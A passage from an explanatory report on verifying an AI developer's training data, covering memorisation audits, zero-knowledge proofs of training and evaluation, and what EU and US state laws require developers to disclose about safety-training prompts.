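The evaluator would still have to trust that the records were complete. It could test for gaps by also searching for some prompts that the developer is known to have used. If the search missed them, the records or the search program would be faulty. The developer could also publish a hash of its training data before training. That would expose later deletions, but it wouldn't prove that the developer had trained only on that data.

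### Proofs about training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to check whether a claimed set of training data really produced a given model. The developer hands the auditor its data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. The auditor then looks for a temporary effect of training:

memorisation of an item = average loss on held-out items − loss on that item

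Memorising a text lowers a model's loss on it, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. Memorisation should jump in the first saved copy after the model trains on an item, and then fade. If it doesn't jump where it should according to the developer's records, the auditor repeats that part of the training and compares the results. The starting weights and the order of the data depend on a hash of the whole dataset, so a developer can't easily invent a different dataset afterwards that would fit the same model.

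The new checks use about 1.3% of the original training compute, plus whatever the auditor needs to repeat parts of the training. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and the memorisation effect also appeared in models with up to a billion. But the method can miss small additions of undisclosed data, and it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. Those are serious gaps for jailbreak prompts, because a few hundred prompts are a tiny share of the data and developers may use them in reinforcement learning. The auditor also sees all the data, so the developer has to trust the auditor to keep it secret.

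A zero-knowledge proof avoids that exposure. It is a cryptographic method that lets a developer prove the result of a calculation without revealing the secret data that went into it. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZkAudit that works in four steps:

1. The developer publishes codes that commit it to its training data and final weights without revealing them.
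2. It proves that training on the committed data produced those weights.
3. An auditor submits a question, such as whether the data contains a particular copyrighted work.
4. The developer publishes the answer and a proof that it calculated the answer from the committed data.

The audits cost as little as $10 for a small recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier. But training is much harder to prove than a single answer, because it involves far more computation and often some randomness (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026, a survey). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ZkAudit's image model had 3.5 million parameters. The largest model in its list of earlier training proofs had 10.1 million, and each training step took 882 seconds to prove. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run in Choi and colleagues' experiments one after another would take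 about 184 days, before allowing for GPT-2's larger size.

Proofs of fine-tuning may be more practical. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Much safety training happens late, so a proof of the last stage could be useful. But the proof starts from a public model and doesn't cover the data used to train that model. ZkAudit has the same limitation when training starts from an existing model.

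Even with a complete training proof, outsiders would still have to trust the developer on some points. The developer might serve a different model, or train its filters on data that the proof doesn't cover.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove how a model was trained by proving its score on a test instead. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The developer can't train that model on the test because it learns the texts only after committing. The estimated proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These estimates add up timings for separate operations on artificial data and are not timings of complete proofs. The method could establish how likely a model is to give a particular refusal, but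 not whether the developer trained it on the prompt.

### What the law requires

None of the four main laws on frontier models in the EU, California, New York and Illinois appears to require developers to publish their safety-training prompts. The EU's AI Act comes closest, since Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the Act's explanatory text, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", for example by listing the main collections of data. A summary can therefore comply without revealing whether a particular jailbreak prompt was in the data.

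European regulators can learn more about a model than the public can. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, and this must cover adversarial testing and fine-tuning for the models that pose the greatest risks. The European Commission can also run its own evaluation of a model and request access to it, including its source code. A separate EU code of practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests black-box access for minor updates, partial internal access for big gains in ability, and full internal access when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

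California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. CalMatters reports that it requires large developers to publish a framework for managing the risks of their models. They must also publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose any role outside evaluators played, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A system card can meet this requirement. The law firm ZwillGen notes that developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

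SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and caps penalties at $1 million. The law's text, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, such as a material contribution to more than $1 billion in damage or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The prohibition would probably not cover a false claim that an image generator blocks sexual pictures of real people, though general consumer-protection law might.

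New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Those auditors may need to examine safety-training records, but the public would learn what the records contain only if an audit report disclosed it.
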